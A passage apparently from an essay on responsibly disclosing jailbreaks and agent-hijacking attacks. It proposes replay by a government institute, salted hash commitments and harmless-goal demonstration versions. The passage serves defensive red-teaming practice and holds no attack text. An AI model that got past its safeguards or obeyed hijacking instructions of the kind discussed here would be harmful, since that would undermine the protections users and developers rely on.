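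Sharing the attack with a government institute as well reduces this conflict of interest. The institute can replay the attack on the original version of the system, publish the number of attempts and successes, and keep the text secret. It needs to run the replay before the developer changes the filters, or have the developer keep a copy of the old system. Anthropic has promised to share new safeguards with US government partners for independent testing when it responds to significant jailbreaks.

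A red team can also delay publishing an attack until the developer has fixed the problem. In the meantime, it can publish a hash of the attack file. When it later releases the file, anyone can check that the text hasn't changed. If the attack is short, the team should add a long random string to the file before hashing it, because otherwise someone could guess the text and confirm the guess by comparing hashes.

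Sometimes the team can publish a version of the attack with a harmless goal, such as making the target print a fixed word. Others can then test whether the method gets past a safeguard without learning how to obtain dangerous instructions. This works best for attacks that hijack an agent, where the target's mistake is to obey the wrong person. It works less well for jailbreaks, because a model may comply with a harmless request when it would have refused a dangerous one.
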